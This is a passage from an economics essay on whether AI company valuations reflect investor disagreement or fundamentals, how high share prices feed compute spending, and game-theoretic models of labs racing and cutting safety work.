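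Caballero's model complicates both tests. Expected growth pushes the required return up while extra saving by the rich pushes it down, and early in the boom the two effects almost cancel out. Rates could then stay low even if investors believed in AI. Damodaran noted that rates were rising in October 2026, but inflation or heavy borrowing can cause that as easily as hopes of growth can.

Investor disagreement could explain why AI shares are expensive while interest rates are low. A minority may expect AI to transform the economy and buy the shares, while most bondholders don't expect a transformation. But Anthropic's price doesn't require one, since revenue of $710 billion is less than 1% of the world economy's current annual output. Investors could all agree that the company will sell a very profitable product in a world that otherwise grows much as before.

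### Which parts of the industry look overpriced?

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, argue that the AI industry is too varied for a single verdict. They propose applying several bubble tests together to each layer of the industry, but they don't run the tests. Their verdicts are judgements based on evidence published up to May 2026, before Anthropic's prospectus.

| Layer | What supports high prices | What could make prices too high |
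|---|---|---|
| Chips | Large sales and high margins while supply is scarce | Investors assume the scarcity will last; a few customers place most orders |
| Cloud companies | Existing customers and strong finances | Companies overbuild for fear of losing customers to rivals |
| Data centres and power | Limited sites and electricity | Equipment becomes obsolete before its owners have repaid their loans |
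| Frontier models | Fast revenue growth | High computing costs, cheap competitors and opaque private deals |
| Applications | Some products become essential to customers' work | Many products are easy to replace |

Overall, Wang and Chen see "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They think the risk of a bubble is greatest for private model developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects, and lowest for the profitable suppliers of chips and computing.

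Running the tests might not show whether AI companies are overpriced. One test checks whether prices grow at an accelerating rate, but a company whose revenue is accelerating would fail it even if its price were fair. Another compares the price with an estimate of fundamental value, so the result depends on the estimate. Anthropic's offer price was fair if Damodaran's central case is right, and nearly five times too high if the worst case is right.

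Wang and Chen's payback test is more concrete. It requires yearly revenue to cover running costs, the wear on the equipment and a return on the money invested. If a data centre costs $50 billion to build and $4 billion a year to run, and its investors want a 10% annual return, it needs $19 billion in yearly revenue if it lasts five years and about $26 billion if it lasts three. The test can identify a bad investment, but it can't show whether the backers all made the same mistake or outbid the doubters.

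### How much do investors disagree?

Analysts' target prices are the easiest measure of disagreement to find, but a poor one. Canaccord had a $135 target for Anthropic on a day when the shares traded below $83 (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). Oppenheimer and Wedbush were also positive, while another analyst called the fall "the real price discovery" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*).

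The average target of $131 is higher than the shares have ever traded. If analysts' opinions were typical of investors', the price would be below the average opinion, whereas Miller's argument implies that a scarce share would be priced above it. More likely, analysts are more optimistic than the people whose money is at stake. Diether, Malloy and Scherbina measured disagreement by the spread of earnings forecasts, which would be a better guide once enough analysts have published them for Anthropic.

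Option trading also suggests disagreement but doesn't prove it, because every contract has a buyer and a seller, and many people use options to protect shares they already own. Inquisitr reported that almost 500,000 contracts on Anthropic had changed hands by noon on 24 November.

Surveys measure opinions directly. In Bank of America's October 2025 survey of fund managers, 54% said that AI shares were in a bubble and 38% said they weren't. This shows a deep split among professionals, although the survey is over a year old and concerns the whole sector. Many of the 54% may also have owned AI shares anyway, like the hedge funds that held technology shares during the dot-com bubble.

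### What would tell the accounts apart?

The accounts differ most in what should happen when more shares become available and the business stays the same.

| Explanation | Effect of a larger float | Average later returns | What would lower prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Price falls | Poor | More shares for sale, easier short selling or fewer optimists |
| Fundamentals | Little change | Normal | Lower revenue or margins |
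| Uncertainty | Little change | Normal, though most companies disappoint | Evidence that rules out very fast growth |
| Speculative growth | Little change | Normal while confidence lasts | A loss of confidence across the industry, then a fall in investment |

Later returns take years to measure, and past booms are only a rough guide. Wang and Chen cite a 2019 study by Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, who found that industries whose share prices had soared were more likely to crash but did not earn lower returns on average. For whole industries, this finding fits uncertainty better than overpricing. It is weaker evidence about individual companies with few shares to trade.

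If a loss of confidence in AI as a whole were driving prices, shares in AI companies should fall together. In early November the Nasdaq lost close to 6% in a day, and Damodaran (2026), in *The AI Trade Deconstructed*, suggested that investors were starting to distinguish between the companies that build data centres, their suppliers and the companies that sell AI products. That counts against explaining every price by investors' confidence in AI as a whole, although a serious crisis could still cause all the shares to fall.

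Disagreement is a poor explanation for the valuations of Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, because their floats are huge and doubters can short their shares cheaply. If their prices are too high, the most likely reason is that most investors have overestimated future demand. Caballero's model fits these companies better than it fits any single lab, since together they own or supply much of the new capital.

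The best evidence for the disagreement explanation comes from CoreWeave in the months after its 2025 listing, when investors who doubted the company were paying heavily to borrow its shares and short them. The borrowing cost doesn't show how far the share price was above investors' average valuation, but neither fundamentals nor uncertainty explains why there would be such a cost.

Anthropic is in between. Fast growth and a reasonable allowance for uncertainty can justify $1.1 trillion, so disagreement isn't needed to explain most of the valuation. It may well explain some of the price movement between $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion, when only a small part of the company was trading and it had published no new accounts. A low cost of borrowing the shares, or a price that holds steady as the lock-ups end, would weaken that explanation.

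OpenAI is the lab whose valuation most plausibly depends on optimists. It loses more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue, its growth has stalled and nobody can sell its shares short. A valuation of $1.25 trillion would require faster growth than Anthropic's $1.1 trillion does, and OpenAI has a worse margin. But the buyers are professionals who can see its accounts, and they may put a high value on a small chance of enormous profits. If they still pay that price after the weak autumn, and it drops without bad news soon after a listing in 2027, disagreement will be the better explanation.

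## How do high share prices turn into spending on compute?

When one investor sells Anthropic shares to another, Anthropic receives nothing. A high share price helps fund data centres only if the company uses it, for example to sell new shares, pay staff in shares or borrow on the basis of its valuation. Managers may also build more data centres because shareholders currently favour companies that do.

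### Selling overpriced shares

If a company's shares are worth $10 but sell for $14, each new share it sells brings in $4 more than the share is worth, and the existing shareholders gain the difference. The company should still avoid projects that lose money. If equipment costs $14 and will be worth only $12, the company does better to put the $14 into government bonds.

*When Does the Market Matter?* (Baker, Stein and Wurgler, 2003) proves in a simple model that a company with overpriced shares should sell as many as it can, build only what it would have built at a fair price, and keep the rest of the money. But a company with underpriced shares gives up some good projects if it has no cash and can't borrow. If a share worth $10 sells for $7, a project that costs $7 has to be worth about $10 before existing shareholders gain from it.

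In one exception that Baker and colleagues mention, investors may refuse to buy new shares if the company will leave their money in the bank, so it has to build or buy something to justify the sale.

*Do Stock Price Bubbles Influence Corporate Investment?* (Gilchrist, Himmelberg and Huberman, 2005) offers another reason to build. Investors may disagree about the value of a company's business, but they agree that $1 of its cash is worth $1. If the market overprices the business by 40%, turning cash into a data centre really worth $1 raises the company's market value by 40 cents. A company that sells 14% of itself to new shareholders collects 14% of that 40 cents, or 5.6 cents. A data centre that costs $1 and is worth 95 cents is then just worth building.

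Each dollar of true value counts as 1 + *n*(*B* − 1) dollars to the existing shareholders, where *n* is the fraction of the company sold and *B* is the share price divided by its true value. In Gilchrist and colleagues' example, interest and wear each cost 10% a year, so equipment normally has to earn 20% a year to pay for itself. If the shares sell for 1.4 times their true value, the equipment has to earn only 14.2% when the company sells 14% of itself, or 17.0% when it sells 7%.

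Like a monopolist, a company usually stops selling new shares while they are still overpriced, because each additional share it sells lowers the price of all the new ones. A very overpriced company that sells few shares may therefore invest only slightly too much. Gilchrist and colleagues think this describes Amazon and Yahoo in the late 1990s, which had enormous valuations but sold little of their equity to the public.

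### Building for shareholders who plan to sell

*The Neoclassical Theory of Investment in Speculative Markets* (Panageas, 2005) adds investment to Scheinkman and Xiong's model of overconfident traders. Its main result is that a company's response to a speculative premium depends on whether the people who control it intend to sell their shares.

In the earlier example, every investor valued a share at $50 if they had to hold it to the end, but it sold for $65 because of the resale option. Suppose a company can build plants with the same prospects as that share. The first costs $40, and each further plant costs $1 more than the last. A company that wants the highest possible share price builds 25 plants, stopping when the next would cost $65. A founder who controls the company and will never sell builds only 10, stopping when the next would cost $50. The resale premium raises the value of a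 plant by 30% but the number of plants by 150%, because the number built depends on how far a plant's value exceeds the $40 cost of the first one.

Most controlling shareholders are between these extremes. They can sell, but a large sale would push down the price, trigger taxes or cost them control. In Panageas's model, the harder it is for them to sell, the less the premium affects what the company builds. Anthropic's founders will largely run the company through a special class of share, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but some also sold shares in the listing. They have reasons to care about both the long run and the current price.

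The effect on investment is largest when investors disagree most about what new equipment will earn, as they often do about young companies and untested technologies. The ability to invest also raises the share price, because a company that can expand whenever its shares are overpriced is worth more to speculators.

Panageas finds that the extra building is efficient in his model. A higher price makes every existing shareholder better off, and every buyer considers the price fair, so no investor would want the company to build less. He judges each investor's gains by that investor's own beliefs, even though the optimists and the people they sell to can't all be right. His standard also leaves out harm to anyone outside the market, which is the main concern about AI.

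Managers can also raise the share price by investing in whatever the market currently overvalues, even without issuing new shares. Polk and Sapienza, in *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment* (2009), call this catering. In their model, a manager counts each dollar of true value as 1 + *αs*/(*s* + *f*) dollars, where *α* is the overpricing, *s* is the rate at which shareholders sell and *f* is the rate at which the overpricing fades.

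Suppose the market overprices a company by 40% and the overpricing lasts two years on average. If shareholders keep their shares for one year on average, the manager will build projects worth as little as 79 cents for each dollar they cost. If shareholders keep their shares for ten years, the minimum is 94 cents. Heavy trading in a company's shares can therefore encourage wasteful investment, even at a company with plenty of cash.

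### Pay, takeovers and loans

Paying staff in shares leaves more cash for compute. If an engineer accepts $1 million of shares priced 40% above their true value, the company gives up only about $714,000 in true value. Employees who doubt the price can ask for cash or more shares, but they can accept a listed company's shares more easily because they can eventually sell them at the market price.

A lab can also use its shares to buy another company. If its shares are overpriced by 40%, it could buy a fairly priced data-centre company with shares priced at $14 billion but worth $10 billion. The lab gains nothing if the other company is equally overpriced, so this advantage shrinks when prices are high across the industry.

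A high valuation makes borrowing easier too. Lenders worry less about a company that investors value at $1 trillion, because it could sell shares to repay them. But if the share price falls, the company still owes the same amount and would have to sell more shares to repay it. Telecom companies ran into this problem after borrowing heavily to build networks in the late 1990s.

### How much did overpricing raise investment in the past?

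Share prices and investment rise together because both respond to good prospects. To isolate the effect of overpricing on investment, researchers need something that raises share prices without making new equipment more profitable.

Gilchrist and colleagues measured investor disagreement by how much analysts disagreed about a company's earnings, as Diether, Malloy and Scherbina had done. Their sample had 18,421 yearly observations of individual companies, ending in 2000. After allowing for changes in profitability in the same year, they found that a rise in disagreement led to higher share prices, more share sales and more investment. The increase in investment peaked a year later, at about half the size of the increase that followed an equally unusual rise in profitability. Some of the increase was due to a slight improvement in profitability.

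Disagreement explained 1.4% of the variation in investment, compared with 48% for profitability, and 5.9% of the variation in share sales. Both disagreement figures probably understate the effect of overpricing, because analysts may disagree less than investors do and the method removes any boom that affected all companies at once. Gilchrist and colleagues also found that sales per dollar of capital at Nasdaq companies began to collapse in 1999 while investment kept rising, which is hard to explain by good prospects alone.

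Baker and colleagues tested whether companies that depend on selling shares change their capital spending more when share prices change. Using 52,101 yearly observations from 1980 to 1999, they sorted companies into fifths by dependence on new shares, which they estimated from cash flow, cash holdings, dividends and debt. When a company's market value rose by an amount equal to its total assets, the least dependent fifth raised yearly capital spending by 1.2% of assets and the most dependent fifth by 3.3%. Average capital spending was 8.2% of assets.

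Share prices might simply carry more information about the prospects of companies that need outside money. To test this, Baker and colleagues looked at share returns over the following three years. High investment tended to precede low returns, especially at companies that needed outside money, as expected if their shares had been overpriced. But this doesn't show that overpriced companies invested too much, because in their model the same pattern appears when underpriced companies invest too little.

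Polk and Sapienza identified overpricing by looking for companies that reported unusually high earnings relative to the cash they received. Earlier studies had found that shares in such companies later did badly. In 31,659 yearly observations, a one-standard-deviation increase in this measure came with an increase in investment equal to 7% of the average. Among companies that sold no shares, the increase was 5%, so raising money by selling overpriced shares can't be the whole explanation.

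The link was about twice as strong at companies with high research spending as at those with low spending, and about 50% stronger at companies whose shares changed hands often. Between 1998 and 2000 it was about 70% stronger than in the full sample. Companies that invested unusually heavily also had lower returns later. But managers who overstate earnings may also be careless about investment, in which case the share price would not be the cause.

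Robert Chirinko and Huntley Schaller estimated that Japan's stock-market bubble raised business investment there by 6% to 9% between 1987 and 1989, as cited by Polk and Sapienza. All these studies suggest that overpricing raises investment by much less than it raises share prices. None of them covered companies growing as fast as the frontier labs.

### Who pays for AI's compute?

Google and Meta can pay for much of their compute with advertising profits. They don't need to sell shares to build a data centre, so their spending should depend less on share prices than a lab's does. Their managers could still cater to shareholders who want more spending on AI.

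Even profitable companies are borrowing. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to the Reuters article "Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges" (November 2026). The Bank of England warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so trouble in one place could spread more easily. It also thought share prices still looked stretched on some measures after recent falls, and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

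A lab's high valuation can help other companies borrow to build data centres for it, even if the lab itself has little debt. Their lenders depend on the lab paying its bills and, if the lab is losing money, on investors continuing to buy its shares. Lenders to Google, by contrast, can rely on its advertising profits, whatever happens to its share price.

OpenAI depends on outside money because it is losing about $44 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic is in a stronger position. Mowshowitz reports that before its listing the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, and that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%.

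Customers have therefore paid for most of Anthropic's past spending, and the company still holds much of the money investors put in. This looks more like selling shares and keeping the cash, as Baker and colleagues advise, than like an immediate building boom. But Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it holds.

| Supplier | Reported commitment | Other reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | About 3.5 gigawatts of capacity from 2027 to 2031, with the chipmaker Broadcom |
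| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Ten years from 2026, up to 5 gigawatts |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | |
| SpaceX | Up to $45 billion | Until May 2029, at its Colossus data centres |

The minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which total $276.2 billion, come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Sean notes that Anthropic pays only as the companies deliver the capacity. The SpaceX figure and the other terms come from InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*.

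Reported totals for Anthropic's compute spending vary with what each reporter counts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) also describes plans for the company to set up its own data centres. Fried puts the total at $637 billion, and Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Spread equally over ten years, which is longer than several of the contracts last, $800 billion would still be $80 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue of $67 billion.

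The $131 billion and the $119.5 billion raised around the listing give Anthropic up to $250 billion, about 90% of the minimum it owes the three cloud companies. The money helps make its promises credible to suppliers, who have to build years before they are fully paid.

A later fall in the share price wouldn't cancel these contracts. If a speculative premium encouraged Anthropic to sign them, the spending could continue long after the premium disappeared.

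### How fast is computing capacity growing?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to its "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months" (October 2026). Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, largely because newer chips suit them better. Counting all chips sold to date, this capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to "Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year..." (November 2026), also by Epoch AI. The group expects this growth to slow.

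Growth in chip sales slowed while the labs' valuations soared, so share prices alone can't have determined how fast sales grew. Chip factories and power plants take years to build. When suppliers can't produce more, extra money from investors mostly raises the price of chips and determines which companies get them. High valuations may therefore have affected how much of the available compute each lab got more than they affected the total, at least in the short run.

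### From Amazon to Anthropic and back

In a circular arrangement, a supplier invests in a customer, and the customer uses the money to buy from the supplier. Amazon and Anthropic have one of the largest such arrangements.

Amazon bought $8.0 billion of convertible notes from Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. These notes are loans that can turn into shares, and they are converting into non-voting preferred shares. Amazon has also arranged a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute, and has an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more.

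Anthropic rents compute from Amazon, which counts the payments as revenue. Under the current agreement, Anthropic will pay at least $110 billion. Amazon can show this commitment to its investors and lenders as evidence of demand, and build data centres to meet that demand. The compute lets Anthropic train models and serve customers, which helps it raise money at a higher valuation.

The higher valuation then raises the value of Amazon's stake. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon's profit included pre-tax gains of $9.5 billion from its investment in Anthropic. A higher valuation can also appear as a loss in Anthropic's own accounts. Mowshowitz explains that an $80 billion reported loss came from the rising value of notes that Anthropic had issued to investors, and that Anthropic had not spent the money.

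The $8.0 billion and the optional $5.0 billion from Amazon together come to less than 12% of the $110.0 billion minimum, so Amazon would be paying itself for only a small part of the revenue. Anthropic has to find most of the rest from customers and other investors, so outside demand has to be real for the arrangement to last.

If Anthropic's customers left, Amazon's stake in the company would lose value, and Amazon might also lose the revenue it had built data centres to earn. Dina reports similar worries about Nvidia, which investors had come to see as a backstop for the AI industry. A supplier that supports its customers can keep them spending through a bad year, but it also loses more if they fail.

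### How much of the spending would happen anyway?

Google and Meta would probably do most of their spending on compute even without a speculative premium in their share prices. They have other sources of money, and their large floats keep any such premium small.

Suppose investors paid 25% too much for Anthropic's shares in every funding round and in the listing. At fair prices, the same shares would have raised about $52 billion less, or 6% to 7% of the company's $800 billion in commitments. Anthropic would still have up to about $198 billion, and could have sold more shares to make up the difference. The overpricing would also have given it little incentive to build unprofitable projects. Anthropic sold about a tenth of itself around the listing, so in Gilchrist and colleagues' model, the overpricing would justify projects worth as little as 97.6 cents for each dollar they cost.

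OpenAI's spending is more exposed to a fall in its valuation. To cover losses of $44 billion a year, it has to sell about 3.5% of itself each year at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 7% at half that valuation. Existing shareholders would dislike selling 7% a year, but the company could survive it. The greater risk is that a lower valuation would make investors doubt that OpenAI could keep raising money, and so refuse to fund it at all. OpenAI would then have to cut spending by much more than the fall in its valuation alone would require.

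Given these figures and the past studies, a reasonable guess is that speculative premiums account for less than a tenth of the industry's spending on compute, though a larger share of OpenAI's. Even if removing the premiums cut chip purchases by a tenth, purchases growing 2.5-fold a year would reach any given level only about six weeks later than they otherwise would. Spending could fall much further if investors lost confidence in AI altogether, as in Caballero's model, where high valuations sustain the investment that justifies them.

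## In theory, does a higher valuation make a lab race?

A lab is racing when it gives up safety work or caution to reach a capability before its rivals. With investors' money, a lab can race harder or be more careful. A profit-seeking lab's choice depends on how much it would gain from leading, how much an accident would harm it and how its rivals behave.

### When does cutting safety pay?

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't describe any real lab. Suppose full safety work slows a lab down and lowers its chance of leading the industry by 10 percentage points. The work also removes a 2% chance of an accident that would cost the lab $1 trillion, which saves it $20 billion on average. Skipping the work gains the lab, on average, a tenth of what leading is worth, so a lab that cares only about money will skip it once leading is worth more than $200 billion.

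An accident might also destroy the value of leading. Suppose the lab is sure to lead if it cuts safety and 90% likely to lead if it doesn't. If accidents reduce its chance of keeping a valuable lead after cutting to 98%, cutting raises that chance by 8 percentage points instead of 10, and the threshold rises to $250 billion. If the safety work removed a 10% risk of an accident, the chance would be 90% with or without cutting, so cutting wouldn't be profitable at any valuation.

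In general, the threshold is *rL*/(*d* − *rq*), where *r* is the accident risk that safety work removes, *L* is what the lab would lose in an accident apart from its lead, *d* is the chance of leading that it gives up by being safe, and *q* is its chance of leading if it cuts safety. If *rq* is at least as large as *d*, there is no threshold, and cutting safety isn't worthwhile at any valuation. A lab with only a one-in-three chance of leading is less likely to have a lead to lose, so *r* would have to reach 30% before this was true.

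These figures count only the lab's own losses, but much of the harm might fall on other people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

Even if a court traces the harm to the lab, limited liability means its shareholders can lose what their shares are worth but don't have to pay damages the company can't afford. If the accident does $1 trillion of harm to others and the lab's existing business is worth $100 billion, the lab goes bankrupt, its owners lose the business and the lead, and the victims bear most of the cost. With the same odds as before, the owners gain from cutting safety once the lead is worth more than $25 billion. If the existing business were worth $400 billion, the threshold would be $100 billion.

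In "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986), the economist Steven Shavell shows that, under liability, people who couldn't pay for the harm they might cause tend to take too little care. A richer company can pay for more of the harm, so it has more reason to prevent that harm.

A higher valuation can therefore make a lab more or less likely to race, depending on which part of the company has become more valuable. In the bankruptcy example, the lab gains from cutting safety when leading is worth more than a quarter of its existing business. It has more reason to take that risk if investors raise their estimate of what the winner will earn, and less if its customers and contracts become more valuable, because it would then lose more in an accident.

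### A race between several teams

A lab's chance of leading also depends on how careful its rivals are. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

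A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. They all choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But its AI is more likely to fail if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least *en*, every team chooses total safety.

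Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 1.

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Three teams, *e* = 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
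| Three teams, *e* = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |

The disaster risk rises with enmity and, in these cases, with the number of teams. The race also becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up, and a leader who knows that a rival is close cuts safety to stay ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people in a two-player race, like the weak teams, made unsafe choices when they had fallen behind, though this finding comes from an exploratory analysis.

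### A bigger prize

Doubling the value of every outcome wouldn't change anyone's behaviour in this model. A higher valuation affects behaviour only if it changes *e*, which measures how much worse losing to a rival is than winning.

Suppose a lab's existing business is worth $500 billion as long as nobody causes a disaster, and leading would add another $500 billion. Losing to a rival is half as good as winning, so *e* is 0.5. If there are three such labs and none knows its own or its rivals' capability, the chance of disaster is 33%. If leading would add $1.5 trillion instead, *e* rises to 0.75 and the chance of disaster rises to 56%. But if the existing business is worth $1.5 trillion and leading would add $500 billion, *e* falls to 0.25 and all three labs choose total safety.

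In more recent models, the answer also depends on the size of the prize relative to what every lab keeps whether or not it wins. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three labs each decide how much of their compute to spend on making models more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time to catch up. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps its business and one also wins a prize. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning.

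According to Gan, a lab will accept another month of delay only if it lowers the industry's cumulative hazard (for small risks, about the same as the probability of catastrophe) by at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is their monthly discount rate, *κ* is how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With Gan's figures, the required reduction is 8.3 percentage points, of which competition for the prize accounts for 7.5. If one rule set the pace for all three labs to maximise their joint profits, a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough.

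Changing the prize while holding the rest of the model fixed gives these results.

| Prize, relative to the business each lab keeps | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8% | 49% |
| Three times as large | 50% | 75% |
| Nine times as large | 95% | 81% |

The percentages are much less reliable than the direction of the effect. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets *κ* so that labs in the middle case spend half their compute on capability research. If the assumed chance of catastrophe at that speed is 25% instead, competition for the prize explains less of the danger. Gan also holds the amount of safety research fixed, so the model can't show whether a richer lab would choose to do more of it.

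*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can race, slow down or pause while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Getting ahead of that knowledge exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

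In the simplest version, disaster occurs at a constant rate *λ* whenever capability is ahead of safety. Firms that start level can't sustain a safe pace if *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Between these values, the firms may either race or keep a safe pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

For example, let *g* be 0.5, *α* be 2 and *β* be 1. The two cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, so a *λ* of 0.8 allows either a race or a safe pace. If *α* rises to 3, the cutoffs rise to 1 and 1.5, and a *λ* of 0.8 no longer allows a safe pace. Multiplying all profits by ten wouldn't change the cutoffs. So a boom that makes AI companies more profitable at every level of capability needn't cause a race, but a boom that increases the extra profit from each advance might.

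### More rivals and more compute

High valuations can also help new labs raise money. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. With each extra lab, the others have one more rival to take the prize from. Each lab also ignores a larger share of the danger it adds, because more of the damage falls on other labs.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that dividing the industry's resources among more firms makes development faster and more dangerous. In the paper's model, firms compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. When there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would lose its chance of winning and still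 suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival.

Tan (2025) takes this reasoning further in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. If a catastrophe would ruin every competitor equally, whoever caused it, the loss does not affect any competitor's decision about whether to go first. A large enough penalty on only the lab that caused the catastrophe would restore each lab's reason to wait, but limited liability restricts the size of that penalty.

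Extra money for compute could make a race either more or less dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, *μ* is the range of the labs' capabilities relative to the advantage a lab can gain by cutting safety. If any lab with enough money can buy what used to require rare skill, the labs' capabilities become more similar and *μ* falls. Small cuts to safety are then more likely to decide who wins. With three labs that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and an *e* of 0.75, lowering *μ* from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 78%.

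If most of the money goes to the lab that is ahead, its lead grows instead. When everyone knows every lab's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, capped at total safety, so a larger lead makes the leader more careful. In this model, an AI boom that funds every lab is therefore more dangerous than one that mainly funds the leader.

### Pay that rewards the short-term price

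None of these race models includes investors. Each lab acts like a single owner who plans to keep whatever it wins. Shareholders who plan to sell may want something different, as Patrick Bolton, José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong showed in "Executive Compensation and Short-Termist Behaviour in Speculative Markets" (2006).

In the model, a manager divides effort between work that raises the company's long-run value and a project that is worth little in the long run but will divide investors' opinions. The second project raises the value of the resale option and therefore the share price. Shareholders who intend to sell soon want the manager to work on it, so they link the manager's pay to the short-term share price. They choose this short-termist pay because they profit from it, although people often blame such pay on managers who have too much influence over the board.

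Suppose a lab can either spend three months testing a new model or release it immediately. Testing would add $2 a share to the company's long-run value. An early release would reduce that value by $3 because of accidents, but add $8 to the value of the resale option because investors disagree about what the model will earn. The share price rises by $2 if the lab tests and by $5 if it releases early. Shareholders who are about to sell prefer the early release, and the people who buy from them bear the later loss.

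The manager's choice depends on when their own shares *vest*, meaning when they can sell them. If a fraction *w* of the manager's pay depends on the short-term price and the rest on long-run value, early release is worth 5*w* − 3(1 − *w*) to the manager and testing is worth 2. The manager therefore releases early if *w* is more than five eighths. Longer vesting lowers *w*, so it can change the decision even if investors stay just as optimistic.

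In *Short-Termist CEO Compensation in Speculative Markets*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2021) found support for this theory by studying chief executives' pay when short-sale constraints were removed for reasons unrelated to the companies' decisions. They did not study safety. The theory applies to AI safety only if investors disagree more about the value of new capabilities than about the value of testing, as they do in the example. That seems likely, but a lab with a reputation for safety might also attract optimistic buyers.

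The shareholders who set the manager's pay may not want longer vesting, since they gain from selling at the higher price. They have more reason to accept it if a lock-up keeps them from selling until the premium has faded. Even then, longer vesting wouldn't remove the prize for winning the race. A manager whose shares vest in ten years still becomes much richer if the lab leads the industry, and still doesn't pay for most of the harm to outsiders.

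### Why catastrophe is missing from share prices

Investors who fear that AI could kill everyone have little reason to pay less for a lab's shares. Suppose there is a 5% chance of this happening next year, and otherwise a share will be worth $100. Ignoring interest and other risks, an investor who accepts the 5% estimate should still pay $100, because cash would also be worthless if everyone died. If the share cost $95, the buyer would make $5 if people survived.

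Selling the share short at $100 doesn't help either. If people survive, the short seller buys it back for $100 and makes nothing, and if they don't, the short seller won't be alive to spend any profit. A fear of extinction could affect how much people save, so economists have looked for it in interest rates instead.

An accident that ruined the lab but left the rest of the economy working would be different. A 5% chance of such an accident should take $5 off the price of the share, because short sellers could spend their winnings. But a share price can't fall below zero, so once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt the lab, the price is the same whether the accident does $1 trillion of harm or $20 trillion.

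This is a problem for anyone who hopes that markets will make labs careful. In the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh, labs count a catastrophe as a loss of their future profits, which gives them some reason to slow down. A manager who cared only about the share price wouldn't have even that reason, and in Gan's model would put as much compute as possible into capability research.

Shareholders could lose their lives as well as their money. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue in "Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value" (2017) that companies should take account of shareholders' concerns beyond money, which could mean accepting a lower share price in return for a safer lab. But even if every shareholder voted to give up money for safety, they would also be protecting many people who own no shares.

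Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. For 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion. To the shareholders of a $1.5 trillion company, avoiding a 1% risk of losing their whole investment would be worth about $15 billion, less than 1/2,000 of that amount.

### How a high valuation could support safety

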